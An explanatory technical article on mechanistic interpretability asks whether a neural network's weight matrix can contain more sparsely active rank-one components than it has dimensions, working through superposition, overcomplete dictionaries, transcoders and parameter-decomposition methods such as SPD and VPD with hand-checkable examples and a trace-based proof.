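# How a weight matrix can hold more sparsely active components than it has dimensions

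## Weight matrices, rank-one components and superposition

A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that a neural network uses to turn one list of values into the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, try to break these matrices into smaller parts because millions of individual numbers are hard to interpret directly. One approach is to write the matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which responds to a single pattern in the input and produces a single pattern in the output. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of these parts needed to rebuild it, which is not necessarily the number the network uses.

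### What a weight matrix does

An activation vector is the list of values, called activations, at some point in a network. A weight matrix W with N rows and d columns multiplies an activation vector x with d entries to produce Wx, which has N entries. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, and that neuron's entry in Wx is the sum of the entries of x weighted by the numbers in the row.

A nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately. The simplest one in common use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron outputs zero unless its weighted sum, plus a constant called the bias, is above zero. A slightly negative bias therefore lets the layer discard small unwanted signals.

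One example of a matrix of realistic size comes from the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained and then decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). The model has four layers, and a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, carries information from layer to layer. In each layer, one matrix multiplies this vector to produce the inputs to 3,072 neurons, which use GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU. So N = 3,072 and d = 768, and the matrix has P = Nd = 2,359,296 parameters.

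### Reading along one direction, writing along another

The outer product of the vectors u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) is the 2×2 matrix u vᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v, so its rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2). Multiplying this matrix by the input x = (2, −1) gives 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 for the first row and 6·2 − 2·1 = 10 for the second.

We can get the same answer more quickly by taking the inner product of v with x, which is 3·2 + 1·(−1) = 5, and multiplying u by it to get 5·(1, 2) = (5, 10). The matrix scales u by how much of the input lies along v. Every output is therefore a multiple of (1, 2), and an input at right angles to v, such as (1, −3), produces zero.

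This is why v is called the read vector and u the write vector. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes the terms of a decomposition this way and adds a gate that determines which inputs each term is active on. A term in an early layer can influence a term in a later layer to the extent that its write vector overlaps with the later term's read vector.

An outer product of two nonzero vectors is a rank-one matrix. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. It equals the number of linearly independent columns, and also of linearly independent rows, so it cannot exceed the smaller of N and d. Adding a second outer product, with write vector (1, 0) and read vector (0, 1), to the matrix above gives a matrix with rows (3, 2) and (6, 2). Its rank is two, because no single outer product equals it. Singular value decomposition,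 the textbook method for splitting a matrix, always returns exactly as many terms as the rank. Its read vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are its write vectors.

But the rank is only the minimum number of terms, and longer sums are possible. The same 2×2 matrix is also the sum of four rank-one matrices, one for each entry, and splitting any term into two halves makes the sum longer still. Because long sums are so easy to construct, their existence proves nothing about the network.

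In what follows, a component is a rank-one term with its own function in the network. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the 2026 work describes such a term as necessary for one specific role and unnecessary otherwise. (Several papers call this a subcomponent and use "component" for a group of them that act together.) Restricting the parts to rank one is a choice made for simplicity. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of much of this work, told the podcast host Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that "you can't get much simpler than a rank one matrix".

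### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, in which "gender" and "royalty" seem to correspond to directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. There is a fair amount of evidence that networks work this way, but it is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues note that it isn't a trivial claim.

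A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so the network represents these features along directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others, an effect called interference.

How bad this is depends on how often features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a single number h stores two on-or-off features, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A pair of ReLUs, one applied to h and one to −h, recovers both features exactly unless both are on, in which case they cancel and h is zero. If each feature is on independently in one input out of a hundred, they cancel in one input out of ten thousand, and the ReLU readout accounts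 for about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are, so the scheme needs both sparse features and a nonlinearity.

Models can learn such schemes in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU model to reconstruct five features after compressing them into two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the model kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store the others too, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

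All of this concerns how activations store features, but the weights also have to act on those features. If an activation vector of d entries carries more than d features, a matrix that treats them separately may need more than d read vectors. A network may also perform more computations on such features than it has neurons, which *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) calls computation in superposition. This raises the question of whether the sum W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ can have more working terms than W has dimensions.

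### Three different numbers

The phrase "than W has dimensions" is ambiguous, as a small matrix shows. Three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, an arrangement that occurs in trained toy models. The matrix that stores them has two rows and three columns, and its columns are the feature directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). It is the sum of three rank-one terms, each of which multiplies one entry of the input by one of these columns. There are therefore more terms than rows, but not more terms than columns. If only the first feature is present, only the first term contributes to the output.

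This matrix has rank two, though, so singular value decomposition returns two terms, each of which reads a mixture of features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard matrix factorisations cannot recover the five mechanisms of the model with five features in two dimensions, because they can find at most as many parts as the matrix's rank.

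The three-feature matrix has three components. That is more than its rank, which is two, but equal to its larger dimension and half its number of parameters, which is six. Every matrix has a rank, a larger dimension and a parameter count, so whether it has more components than dimensions depends on which of these is used for comparison.

| Matrix | Rank at most | Larger dimension | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
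| Three features in a plane (2 × 3) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Five features in a plane (2 × 5) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Square matrix in a language model (768 × 768) | 768 | 768 | 589,824 |
| Matrix that feeds the neurons (3,072 × 768) | 768 | 3,072 | 2,359,296 |

In the last matrix of the table, the read vectors have 768 dimensions and the write vectors have 3,072. With up to 768 components, the vectors within each set could all be at right angles to one another. From 769 to 3,072 components, only the read vectors have to overlap. Above 3,072, both sets have to overlap, and both are overcomplete, meaning that they contain more vectors than their space has dimensions.

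The third number, the parameter count P, is the dimension of parameter space, where a matrix is a single vector made by listing all its entries in one long row. Each rank-one term is also a vector in this space. Up to P of these terms can be linearly independent. For example, splitting a matrix into its single entries gives P rank-one matrices, none of which is a combination of the rest. Having more terms than the rank or the larger dimension forces read or write vectors to overlap, which causes interference that a network may be able to tolerate. With more than P terms, at least one term must also be a weighted sum of the others.

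Most of the confusion about the question comes from mixing these three numbers. "A matrix can hold more components than dimensions" and "a network cannot hold more mechanisms than parameters" sound like rival claims, yet both can be true of the same matrix. Between 3,072 and 2,359,296 there is a factor of 768 to spare. Square matrices make the muddle worse, because their rank limit and their larger dimension coincide, and a reader who learns the subject from them has no reason to keep the two apart. (The word "capacity" has the same trouble on the side of activations, where Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that go by that name.)

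### How the question arose

The question took its present form in October 2024 with *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It describes how to pack many small networks into one large network if only a few of them run on any given input, and argues that the number that fits grows with the large network's parameter count rather than its neuron count. It also concludes from this construction that there is no superposition in parameter space. Some of the mathematics was wrong because the construction's errors grew too much from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixed this in June 2025 by changing the construction, and the number of small networks that fit still grew with the parameter count.

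One by-product of the first post mattered for what came next. In its construction, the parameter vector of the large network is simply the sum of the parameter vectors of the small ones. If trained networks were at all like that, a suitable search might recover the parts from the sum. Methods that attempt this go by the name of parameter decomposition, and three of them followed in a fairly direct line:

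- Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, splits a network's whole parameter vector into a sum of simple vectors, and on each input trains the few that gradients mark as most influential to reproduce the network's output.
- Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, in June of that year, splits each weight matrix into rank-one terms and learns to predict which of them it can remove on a given input, by random amounts, without changing the output.
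- Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the method of the 2026 work on the four-layer language model, adds removals that an optimiser chooses in order to do the most damage, so that a term counts as dispensable only if its absence survives a hostile test.

The VPD report is dated April 2026, and Goodfire published it on its website on 5 May. Others have since built on it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) searches only for the mechanisms that handle a chosen subset of the data, which greatly reduces computation. Cao and colleagues tie each rank-one term to a feature in the activations.

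APD's parts can have any rank and can span several layers, so comparing their number with one matrix's dimensions is indirect. SPD and VPD decompose each matrix separately, and both explicitly allow more terms than linear algebra requires. The SPD paper allows the number of terms to exceed the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, which is the rank limit. The VPD paper allows it to exceed the larger dimension as well. Both papers state that the purpose is to find mechanisms that operate on features in superposition.

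The number of terms a method is allowed can far exceed the matrix's dimensions. Cao and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small, an older language model whose first neuron-feeding matrix also measures 3,072 by 768. They gave every method 24,576 terms, which is eight times the larger dimension and about one per cent of the matrix's parameter count. The number allowed doesn't establish how many components a matrix holds, because some terms may go unused. In the VPD decomposition of the four-layer model, roughly three quarters of the available terms ended up with no detectable role.

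## Overcomplete dictionaries of activations and how far weights resemble them

The idea of decomposing weights into more components than dimensions came from the study of activations. Some of the reasoning carries over, because high-dimensional spaces have room for many directions that barely overlap, and rank-one matrices overlap even less than the vectors that form them. But unlike an activation vector, a weight matrix is the same sum of components on every input, so its sparsity can't come from leaving components out of the sum on some inputs.

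### Activations as sparse sums

Here, a dictionary is a fixed list of n feature directions f₁, …, f_n. It describes an activation vector x as a sum x = a₁f₁ + … + a_n f_n, with coefficients a₁, …, a_n. If the dictionary is overcomplete and its directions span the space, every x can be written as infinitely many such sums, so the existence of one is as uninformative as it is for weight matrices. A dictionary is interesting if it describes nearly every activation the network produces with only k nonzero coefficients, where k is much smaller than n.

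Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn overcomplete dictionaries from a model's activations. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 released matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. The activation spaces had between 576 and 4,096 dimensions, and the dictionaries had 4.5 to 85 times as many directions as dimensions.

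### How many directions nearly fit

The overlap of two unit vectors is their inner product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. If the vectors are random, we can rotate the coordinates so that one of them is (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap is then the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The overlap is negative as often as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d. In 768 dimensions that is 0.036, or about two degrees from a right angle. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the same fact geometrically: almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point we take as the pole.

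Some pairs of directions overlap more than is typical. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) estimates that among K random directions, the largest overlap with a given direction is about √(2 ln K)/√d. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.16. The estimate grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K, so adding many more directions increases the largest overlap only slightly.

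From this we can also work out how many directions fit if no overlap may exceed some tolerance ε. A random pair exceeds ε with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). K directions form fewer than K²/2 pairs, so as long as K is no more than exp(dε²/4), there is some chance that no pair exceeds ε, and a suitable set must exist. For a fixed ε, this guaranteed number grows exponentially with d, and *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives a similar estimate. The number also rises steeply with ε. In 768 dimensions, it is about 2,000 at a tolerance of 0.2 and about 32 million at 0.3.

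At a tolerance of 0.1, the exponential bound guarantees only six directions in 768 dimensions, although 768 perpendicular ones exist, so it is a poor guide at the width of a small language model. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the theorem that papers on superposition usually cite. Applied directly at the same tolerance, the lemma guarantees more directions than there are coordinate axes only when the space has nearly 30,000 dimensions. Numerical search does far better than either guarantee. Luisto found 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions with no overlap above 0.082, whereas the worst pair among 8,000 random directions would overlap by about 0.2. A space of this size can therefore hold about ten times as many nearly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and this result doesn't depend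 on the asymptotic theorems.

Arranging vectors carefully can remove the worst overlaps, but it can hardly lower the typical one. The mean squared overlap of n unit vectors in d dimensions is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees reach this lower bound exactly, since each pair has an overlap of size 1/2 and the formula gives 1/4. For 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the bound corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.034, compared with 0.036 for random vectors.

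This makes near-orthogonality weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Borobia and colleagues measured each dictionary's cross-talk, which is how much the best linear readout of one feature picks up from the others. Random directions had cross-talk almost exactly at the floor, while all 40 released matrices were above it, by up to 20 per cent. Sparse autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model were almost at the floor, so the excess comes from what the model learned.

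Direct evidence on whether language models keep directions nearly perpendicular is mixed, and most of it concerns token embeddings, the vectors for words and word fragments. Luisto measured an average overlap of 0.27 between GPT-2's embeddings, whereas random vectors would average zero. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared dozens of models and found two groups. In one, made up mostly of narrower models, the embeddings are not close to perpendicular. In the other, the overlap of unrelated tokens mostly stays within about 0.09. Embeddings are only a proxy for features, though, because a token's vector may well be a mixture of several features, and two mixtures can overlap strongly even if the features do not. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) also cautions that the number of directions available does not show how many a trained model uses.

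### Reading the active features back

Besides having room for the n feature directions, the network has to work out from d numbers which features are present. A case small enough to check by hand has 32 features in 16 dimensions. The first 16 directions are the coordinate axes. The other 16 are perpendicular to one another, and each has an entry of +1/4 or −1/4 in every position. Each axis overlaps each direction in the second group by 1/4 in size, which is 1/√16, and two different directions in the same group have zero overlap.

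Suppose the activation is 3 times the first axis plus 2 times a direction h from the second group whose first entry is +1/4. Its inner product with the first axis is 3 + 2/4 = 3.5, and its inner product with h is 2 + 3/4 = 2.75. Its inner product with each of the other 30 directions is at most 0.75 in absolute value, so the two active features are easy to identify. Solving a + b/4 = 3.5 and a/4 + b = 2.75 then gives their exact strengths, a = 3 and b = 2.

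The scheme can fail when four features are active. For a standard choice of signs, the sum of the first four axes equals the sum of four directions from the second group. Both sums use four features at strength one, so no procedure can determine from the activation alone which four are active.

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that asks when a few measurements determine a sparse list of numbers, supplies the general rule. If k of n entries are nonzero, recovering them takes on the order of k·log(n/k) measurements. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) explains that about this many are necessary for uniformly accurate recovery, and that random measurements are enough for a practical algorithm to succeed. For activations, the measurements are the d entries of the vector. With 24,576 features of which 50 are active, the expression is about 310, comfortably below 768. With 500 active it is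 about 1,950, and recovery is no longer plausible. (These figures leave out a constant factor, so they give only the scale.)

Neural networks can hold fewer features than this rule seems to allow, for two reasons. First, a layer has only a single linear map and a simple nonlinearity to read the features, whereas a recovery algorithm can take as many steps as it likes. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the rule as an upper limit on superposition in their toy models. Second, they point out that k grows with the dictionary. If each feature is active on a fixed fraction p of inputs, then k is about pn, and the rule requires d to be at least about n·p·log(1/p). The number of features can then grow only in proportion to d, not exponentially, though it still depends strongly on how rarely each feature is active. Again leaving out constants, features active on one input in a hundred allow about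 22 per dimension, and features active on one in a thousand allow about 145. Computing with features is also harder than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks the number of features a layer can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its neuron count, even where storage could grow exponentially.

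### Rank-one matrices as vectors

The same geometry applies to weights once we treat a matrix as a vector with P = Nd entries. The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For rank-one matrices, whose entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j, this sum splits into two factors:

⟨u vᵀ, u′v′ᵀ⟩ = Σ_i Σ_j u_i v_j u′_i v′_j = (u·u′)(v·v′).

As a check, the two outer products in the earlier 2×2 example have rows (3, 1), (6, 2) and (0, 1), (0, 0). Only the top right entry is nonzero in both, so their inner product is 1·1 = 1. Their write vectors, (1, 2) and (1, 0), have inner product 1, and so do their read vectors, (3, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying these two inner products also gives 1.

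If all four vectors are random unit vectors, the two write vectors typically overlap by about 1/√N in size and the two read vectors by about 1/√d, so the matrices overlap by about 1/√(Nd). For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, the write vectors overlap by 0.018, the read vectors by 0.036, and the matrices by only 0.00065. Two random vectors in a space of 2,359,296 dimensions would typically overlap by the same amount, although a rank-one matrix is specified by only N + d − 1 = 3,839 free numbers.

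A small inner product between rank-one matrices does not show that a weight matrix has room for an enormous number of separate components, because one factor of the product can still be large. Two rank-one matrices with the same read vector and perpendicular write vectors have an inner product of zero, yet every input that engages one engages the other just as much. The product (u·u′)(v·v′) measures how much the second matrix adds along u when the input is v, and leaves out whatever that matrix writes in other directions. On the input v, the second matrix outputs (v′·v)u′, which has a typical length of 0.036, compared with 0.00065 for the product. A later part of the network that reads some other direction may read this output. Overlap between read vectors therefore matters for interference, however close to perpendicular the matrices are in parameter space.

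### A weight matrix is one fixed sum

A larger difference is that an activation vector is a new sum for each input, with coefficient zero for absent features, while the weight matrix is a fixed sum. W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ includes all C components at full strength on every input, even those unrelated to that input.

Sparsity can arise only when the matrix acts on an input. The product is Wx = Σ (v_c·x)u_c, so the input determines how much of each write vector u_c appears in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways in which parameters can go unused on an input. The input may be perpendicular to the directions they read, so that they contribute nothing, or they may contribute to a ReLU neuron that stays below its threshold and outputs zero. When there are more read vectors than dimensions, an input is rarely perpendicular to all the read vectors of the unused components, because an input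 along one read vector will overlap slightly with most of the others. A network with many components must therefore rely heavily on ReLUs to remove the resulting small contributions, or on later layers being insensitive to them.

The 32 directions in 16 dimensions show that the sparse description of an activation can be badly misleading about weights. The identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, is the sum of 32 rank-one matrices ½·f fᵀ, one for each direction f in the dictionary. Each matrix returns half of the input's component along f. If the input is the first axis, the activation has one active feature and 31 absent ones, but the term for the first axis returns only half of the input. The 16 terms of the second group together supply the other half, although each of their directions overlaps with the input by only 1/4. Deleting these 16 terms because their features are absent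 would halve the output.

That calculation never discards the small overlaps. Suppose instead that 32 ReLU neurons each read one of the 32 directions, each with a bias of −0.3. On the same input, the neuron for the first axis receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and is active. Every other neuron receives at most 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 and outputs zero. The read vectors and their overlaps are the same as before, but for this input we could now delete 31 of the matrix's 32 rows without changing the result.

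Parameter decomposition uses this kind of deletion as its test. In VPD, each component has a causal importance between zero and one on each input. Multiplying the component by any factor between its causal importance and one must leave the output nearly unchanged. Although these factors resemble the sparse coefficients of an activation, they are applied only in the test, and the network itself always runs with every factor equal to one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal importance from its activation, which depends on v_c·x. They expect superposition to make inputs interact with more components than are causally important.

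Sparse recovery also does not help extract the components from W. W is a single sum containing all the components, so the number present, k, equals the total number, n. *Compressive Sensing* states the bound as k·log(en/k) measurements, where e is the base of natural logarithms. When k equals n, the bound is n measurements, so there is no saving. The entries of W alone cannot show which components are used together. That information has to come from running the network on many inputs.

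### Transcoders

Transcoders, a popular kind of dictionary, look very much like a decomposition of weights. A transcoder stands in for an MLP layer, the part of a language model in which one matrix feeds a set of neurons and a second matrix carries their outputs back to the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a transcoder as a wider layer that learns to imitate the original one. Each of its hidden units, or latents, has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the original layer's, plus a penalty on the latents' activations that keeps most of them at zero.

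A transcoder latent's encoder and decoder vectors resemble read and write vectors, which makes transcoders convenient. Along the direct path between two latents, the earlier one's influence on the later one is its activation multiplied by the inner product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. This inner product is the same for all inputs. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

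But a transcoder is a new network with more parts than the original layer. In GPT-2 small, a transcoder with 24,576 latents has 24,576 nonlinearities, while the MLP layer has 3,072. Its encoder and decoder vectors contain 37,748,736 numbers, eight times as many as the layer's two weight matrices together. The outer product of a latent's decoder and encoder vectors is a 768×768 matrix, so a sum of these products does not have the shape of either weight matrix. The training objective also depends on the original weights only through the layer's outputs, so any layer that gave the same outputs on the training data would lead to the same objective.

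The person who trains a transcoder chooses how many latents it has, so that number is not a count of the components in a weight matrix. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with between 32,000 and a million latents for one layer of the open model Gemma 3 4B, and looked for latents that reappeared in a second training run. The smallest transcoder had about 9,800 of these, roughly 30 per cent of its dictionary, while the largest had about 22,000, or 2 per cent. In the smallest, more than three quarters of the reappearing latents each closely matched a single neuron of the original layer, in both what they read and what they wrote.

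They also compared how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input. The two agreed mainly where latents matched neurons. The remaining latents varied more between runs and stayed closer to their random starting values, but many of them respond to specific properties of text, such as a particular pair of words, that no single neuron singles out. A dictionary can therefore describe what a layer's activations represent well but do a poor job of identifying the parts that compute them.

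Parameter decomposition avoids this by tying its components to the weights. For each matrix, VPD defines an extra term equal to W minus the sum of the components, so the components and this term always sum to W. Training pushes the extra term to be small and requires the network to work without it. These constraints rule out inventing a larger network with similar behaviour, but an overcomplete decomposition that satisfies them need not be unique.

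## Which rank-one terms count as components, and why a linear map has no extra ones

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one terms in infinitely many ways. We can split terms to make the sum longer, or change every term while keeping the same number of them. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of f fᵀ over any two perpendicular unit vectors f, so rotating the pair gives a new sum. The explainer *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* notes that the difficult part is finding the terms that describe the network's calculations. We have to decide which terms qualify as components before we can count them. Under the definition that parameter decomposition uses, the count depends on what the network does with the matrix's output. A matrix that the network uses only linearly has at most as many components as it has input dimensions.

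### Four requirements

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements: parameter faithfulness, minimality, mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity.

Parameter faithfulness means that the terms add up to W, which rules out substitutes that merely behave like it, such as transcoders.

Minimality means that as few terms as possible are needed on each input. A term is needed, or causally important, if the output changes when we ablate it, that is, when we remove some or all of it from W. This rules out adding terms to the sum by splitting existing ones in half. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper that when a needed term splits into two, both halves are needed, so the penalty on needed terms goes up. Some penalties on activations don't go up when a feature is split. If we penalize the square of each coefficient in a dictionary of activations, a feature at strength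 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but two copies of it at strength ½ add only ½ in total. Causal importance doesn't shrink in this way, because removing either half changes the output. Each half adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of 2.

Mechanistic faithfulness means that every subset of the terms that includes the needed ones gives the right output. If an input leaves ten terms unneeded, there are 1,024 such subsets. The output must also be right when any of the ten are only partially removed. A weaker test would remove all ten at once and check only that output. Suppose that one term adds 3 to some output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test can pass them as unneeded. But removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so both count as needed under mechanistic faithfulness.

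Braun and colleagues had already described both versions in the APD paper and adopted the stricter one as their definition. There are far too many combinations to check directly, so APD uses gradients instead.

Treating W itself as the only component passes all these tests but is useless. Simplicity rules this out by requiring each component to involve as little computation as possible. Restricting the terms to rank one achieves most of this, but not all. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a hand-built network in which 64 small circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit runs at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that start from, or write to, the same neurons. If two terms share a write vector u, their sum is u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. All eight terms in a group can merge this way, so eight rank-one terms can replace the original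 64. Each input needs one term in either case, so minimality doesn't favor either version.

VPD favours the finer version by adding a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often the network needs a term. If the network needs a term on n inputs in a batch, the penalty is essentially n·log₂(1 + n). Suppose each of the eight circuits in a group runs on 100 inputs. The total penalty for eight separate terms is then 8·100·log₂(101), or about 5,300, while the penalty for the merged term is 800·log₂(801), or about 7,700. The problem also occurs outside hand-built networks. In some VPD decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of terms that took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the read vector and the other when it pointed strongly against it.

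So whether we count eight components or 64 depends on the penalty we choose, not on linear algebra alone. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they lack a general measure of how simple a component is, and that they are not confident their penalty is the best one. The requirements can also conflict, and in practice training minimises a weighted sum of penalties, so any reported number of components depends on the weighting. The limit for linear maps holds however we measure simplicity, because it follows from the requirements on sums and subsets.

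### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

The VPD paper contains a counterexample that shows what can go wrong if the right output isn't required from every subset. Each data point x in the training set gets its own low-rank component θ_x, chosen so that a network with θ_x as its only weights gives the same output on x as the original network. Each θ_x is declared needed on x and on no other input. A filler component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the θ_x, is declared never needed.

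This construction is a lookup table of the training data, but it still meets the criteria for a good decomposition. The filler guarantees parameter faithfulness. Minimality is nearly ideal because each input needs only one component. The construction also does well on the measures of simplicity, because each invented component has low rank and is needed only once. The filler is never needed, so it adds nothing to the penalties, however complicated it is. We could build the construction from the network's outputs alone, and it would tell us nothing about how the network computes those outputs or what it does on new data.

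Mechanistic faithfulness rules out this decomposition, in which each data point x has its own component θ_x. Because x needs only θ_x, the output on x must stay correct when we add back any of the other components, in any combination and at any strength. But we chose the component for a different data point y without considering x, so adding it to the weights will generally change the output on x.

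An example similar to one in *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* again uses the 2×2 identity matrix and can be computed by hand. It has five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, and each vector f has the term f fᵀ, which returns f unchanged when the input is f. The five terms add up to 2.5 times the identity, so the filler is −1.5 times the identity. For an input along one of the five vectors, the matching term alone gives the right answer, and so does the full sum including the filler. Sums in between can be wrong. The matching term plus half the filler returns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 times the input, and the matching term plus the whole filler returns −0.5 times the input, which points in the opposite direction.

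This fake decomposition does better on minimality than the genuine split of the identity into two perpendicular directions. It needs only one term per input, whereas the genuine split needs both terms on most inputs. One term is enough because the function that predicts causal importance uses the input to select the matching term, which moves part of the computation out of the matrix and into the selection. The random and adversarial removals in SPD and VPD prevent this, because a decomposition that relies on exact selection produces errors under them.

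Braun and colleagues gave an earlier form of the same counterexample, in which the invented components are complete expert networks for particular tasks and the last component again makes up the difference. Components that pass the strict test also let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the network's behaviour on many. If one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains the output on x₂, their union must give the right output on both inputs. With a lookup table, the combined components would interfere with one another.

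### Counting the components of a linear map

Suppose that W is a square matrix with d rows and d columns, that it is invertible, and that the network uses its output Wx as it stands, with no nonlinearity to discard small errors. Suppose also that W is the sum of C rank-one terms, and that each term has a feature f_c of its own, on which it is the only term needed. Removing all the other terms must then leave the output on f_c unchanged:

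u_c v_cᵀ f_c = W f_c.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of W gives

(W⁻¹u_c v_cᵀ) f_c = f_c.

The matrix in brackets is again an outer product, of a = W⁻¹u_c and v_c. Its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the products of matching entries of a and v_c, so the trace equals the inner product v_c·a. Because the matrix returns f_c unchanged, (v_c·f_c)a = f_c. Taking the inner product of both sides with v_c gives (v_c·f_c)(v_c·a) = v_c·f_c. If v_c·f_c were zero, the term would output zero on f_c, which an invertible W does not. We can therefore divide by v_c·f_c to get v_c·a = 1, so each of the C matrices has trace 1.

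Their sum is W⁻¹ times the sum of all the terms, which is W⁻¹W, the identity. The identity has d ones on its diagonal, so its trace is d. Since the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, C = d.

This proof does not restrict the angles between features or the choice of read and write vectors. For example, the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap considerably, but the identity still splits into one term for each. The first term reads along (1, −1) and writes (1, 0), and the second reads along (0, 1) and writes (1, 1). Each read vector is perpendicular to the other term's feature, so each term outputs zero when only the other's feature is present. In a linear map, overlapping features can each have their own term as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

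The proof used only the sum and the weaker test, in which all unneeded terms are removed together. These conditions allow filler, which has no feature of its own and so need not have trace 1. In the example with five vectors in a plane, the five matching terms have trace 1 each and the filler has trace −3, which gives the required total of 2. Mechanistic faithfulness rules out such filler, because adding or removing it must make no difference on any feature. Its output on every feature is therefore zero, and if the features span the space, the filler is zero everywhere.

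Mechanistic faithfulness also limits the number of components in a matrix of any shape. In a linear map, we can remove a term on its own without changing the output only if the term contributes nothing. For each feature f_c, the read vector v_c is therefore not perpendicular to f_c, but every other term's read vector must be. If f₁ were a weighted sum of the other features, v₁ would be perpendicular to f₁, which is a contradiction. The C features are therefore linearly independent, so C is at most d, the number of columns. This limit can be higher than the rank. The 2×3 matrix that stores three features in a plane has rank two but three components, because its inputs lie on three separate axes.

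In practice, the network's output only has to stay nearly unchanged, but allowing small errors raises the limit on components only slightly when W is a multiple of the identity. Suppose each term reads along its own feature and comes within 10 per cent of the right output. The trace of each matrix in the proof is then at least 0.9, so C is at most d/0.9. With 768 dimensions, the limit rises from 768 to 853, still far below the thousands of features that a space of that size might represent in superposition.

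### Three features in a plane

A space with more features than dimensions makes the limit harder to accept, because it seems natural to give each feature its own component. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, worked through a small case. Let W be 5 times the 2×2 identity matrix, and let the activations represent three features along the unit vectors v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866), which lie at 120 degrees to one another. A sensible-looking decomposition has one term per feature, 5 v vᵀ, which multiplies its own feature by 5. The three terms have the rows

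- (5, 0) and (0, 0) for v₁,
- (1.25, −2.17) and (−2.17, 3.75) for v₂,
- (1.25, 2.17) and (2.17, 3.75) for v₃.

Their sum is 7.5 times the identity, which is 1.5 times W. Comparing traces shows the same mismatch without writing out the matrices. Each term has trace 5, so their sum has trace 15, but W has trace 10.

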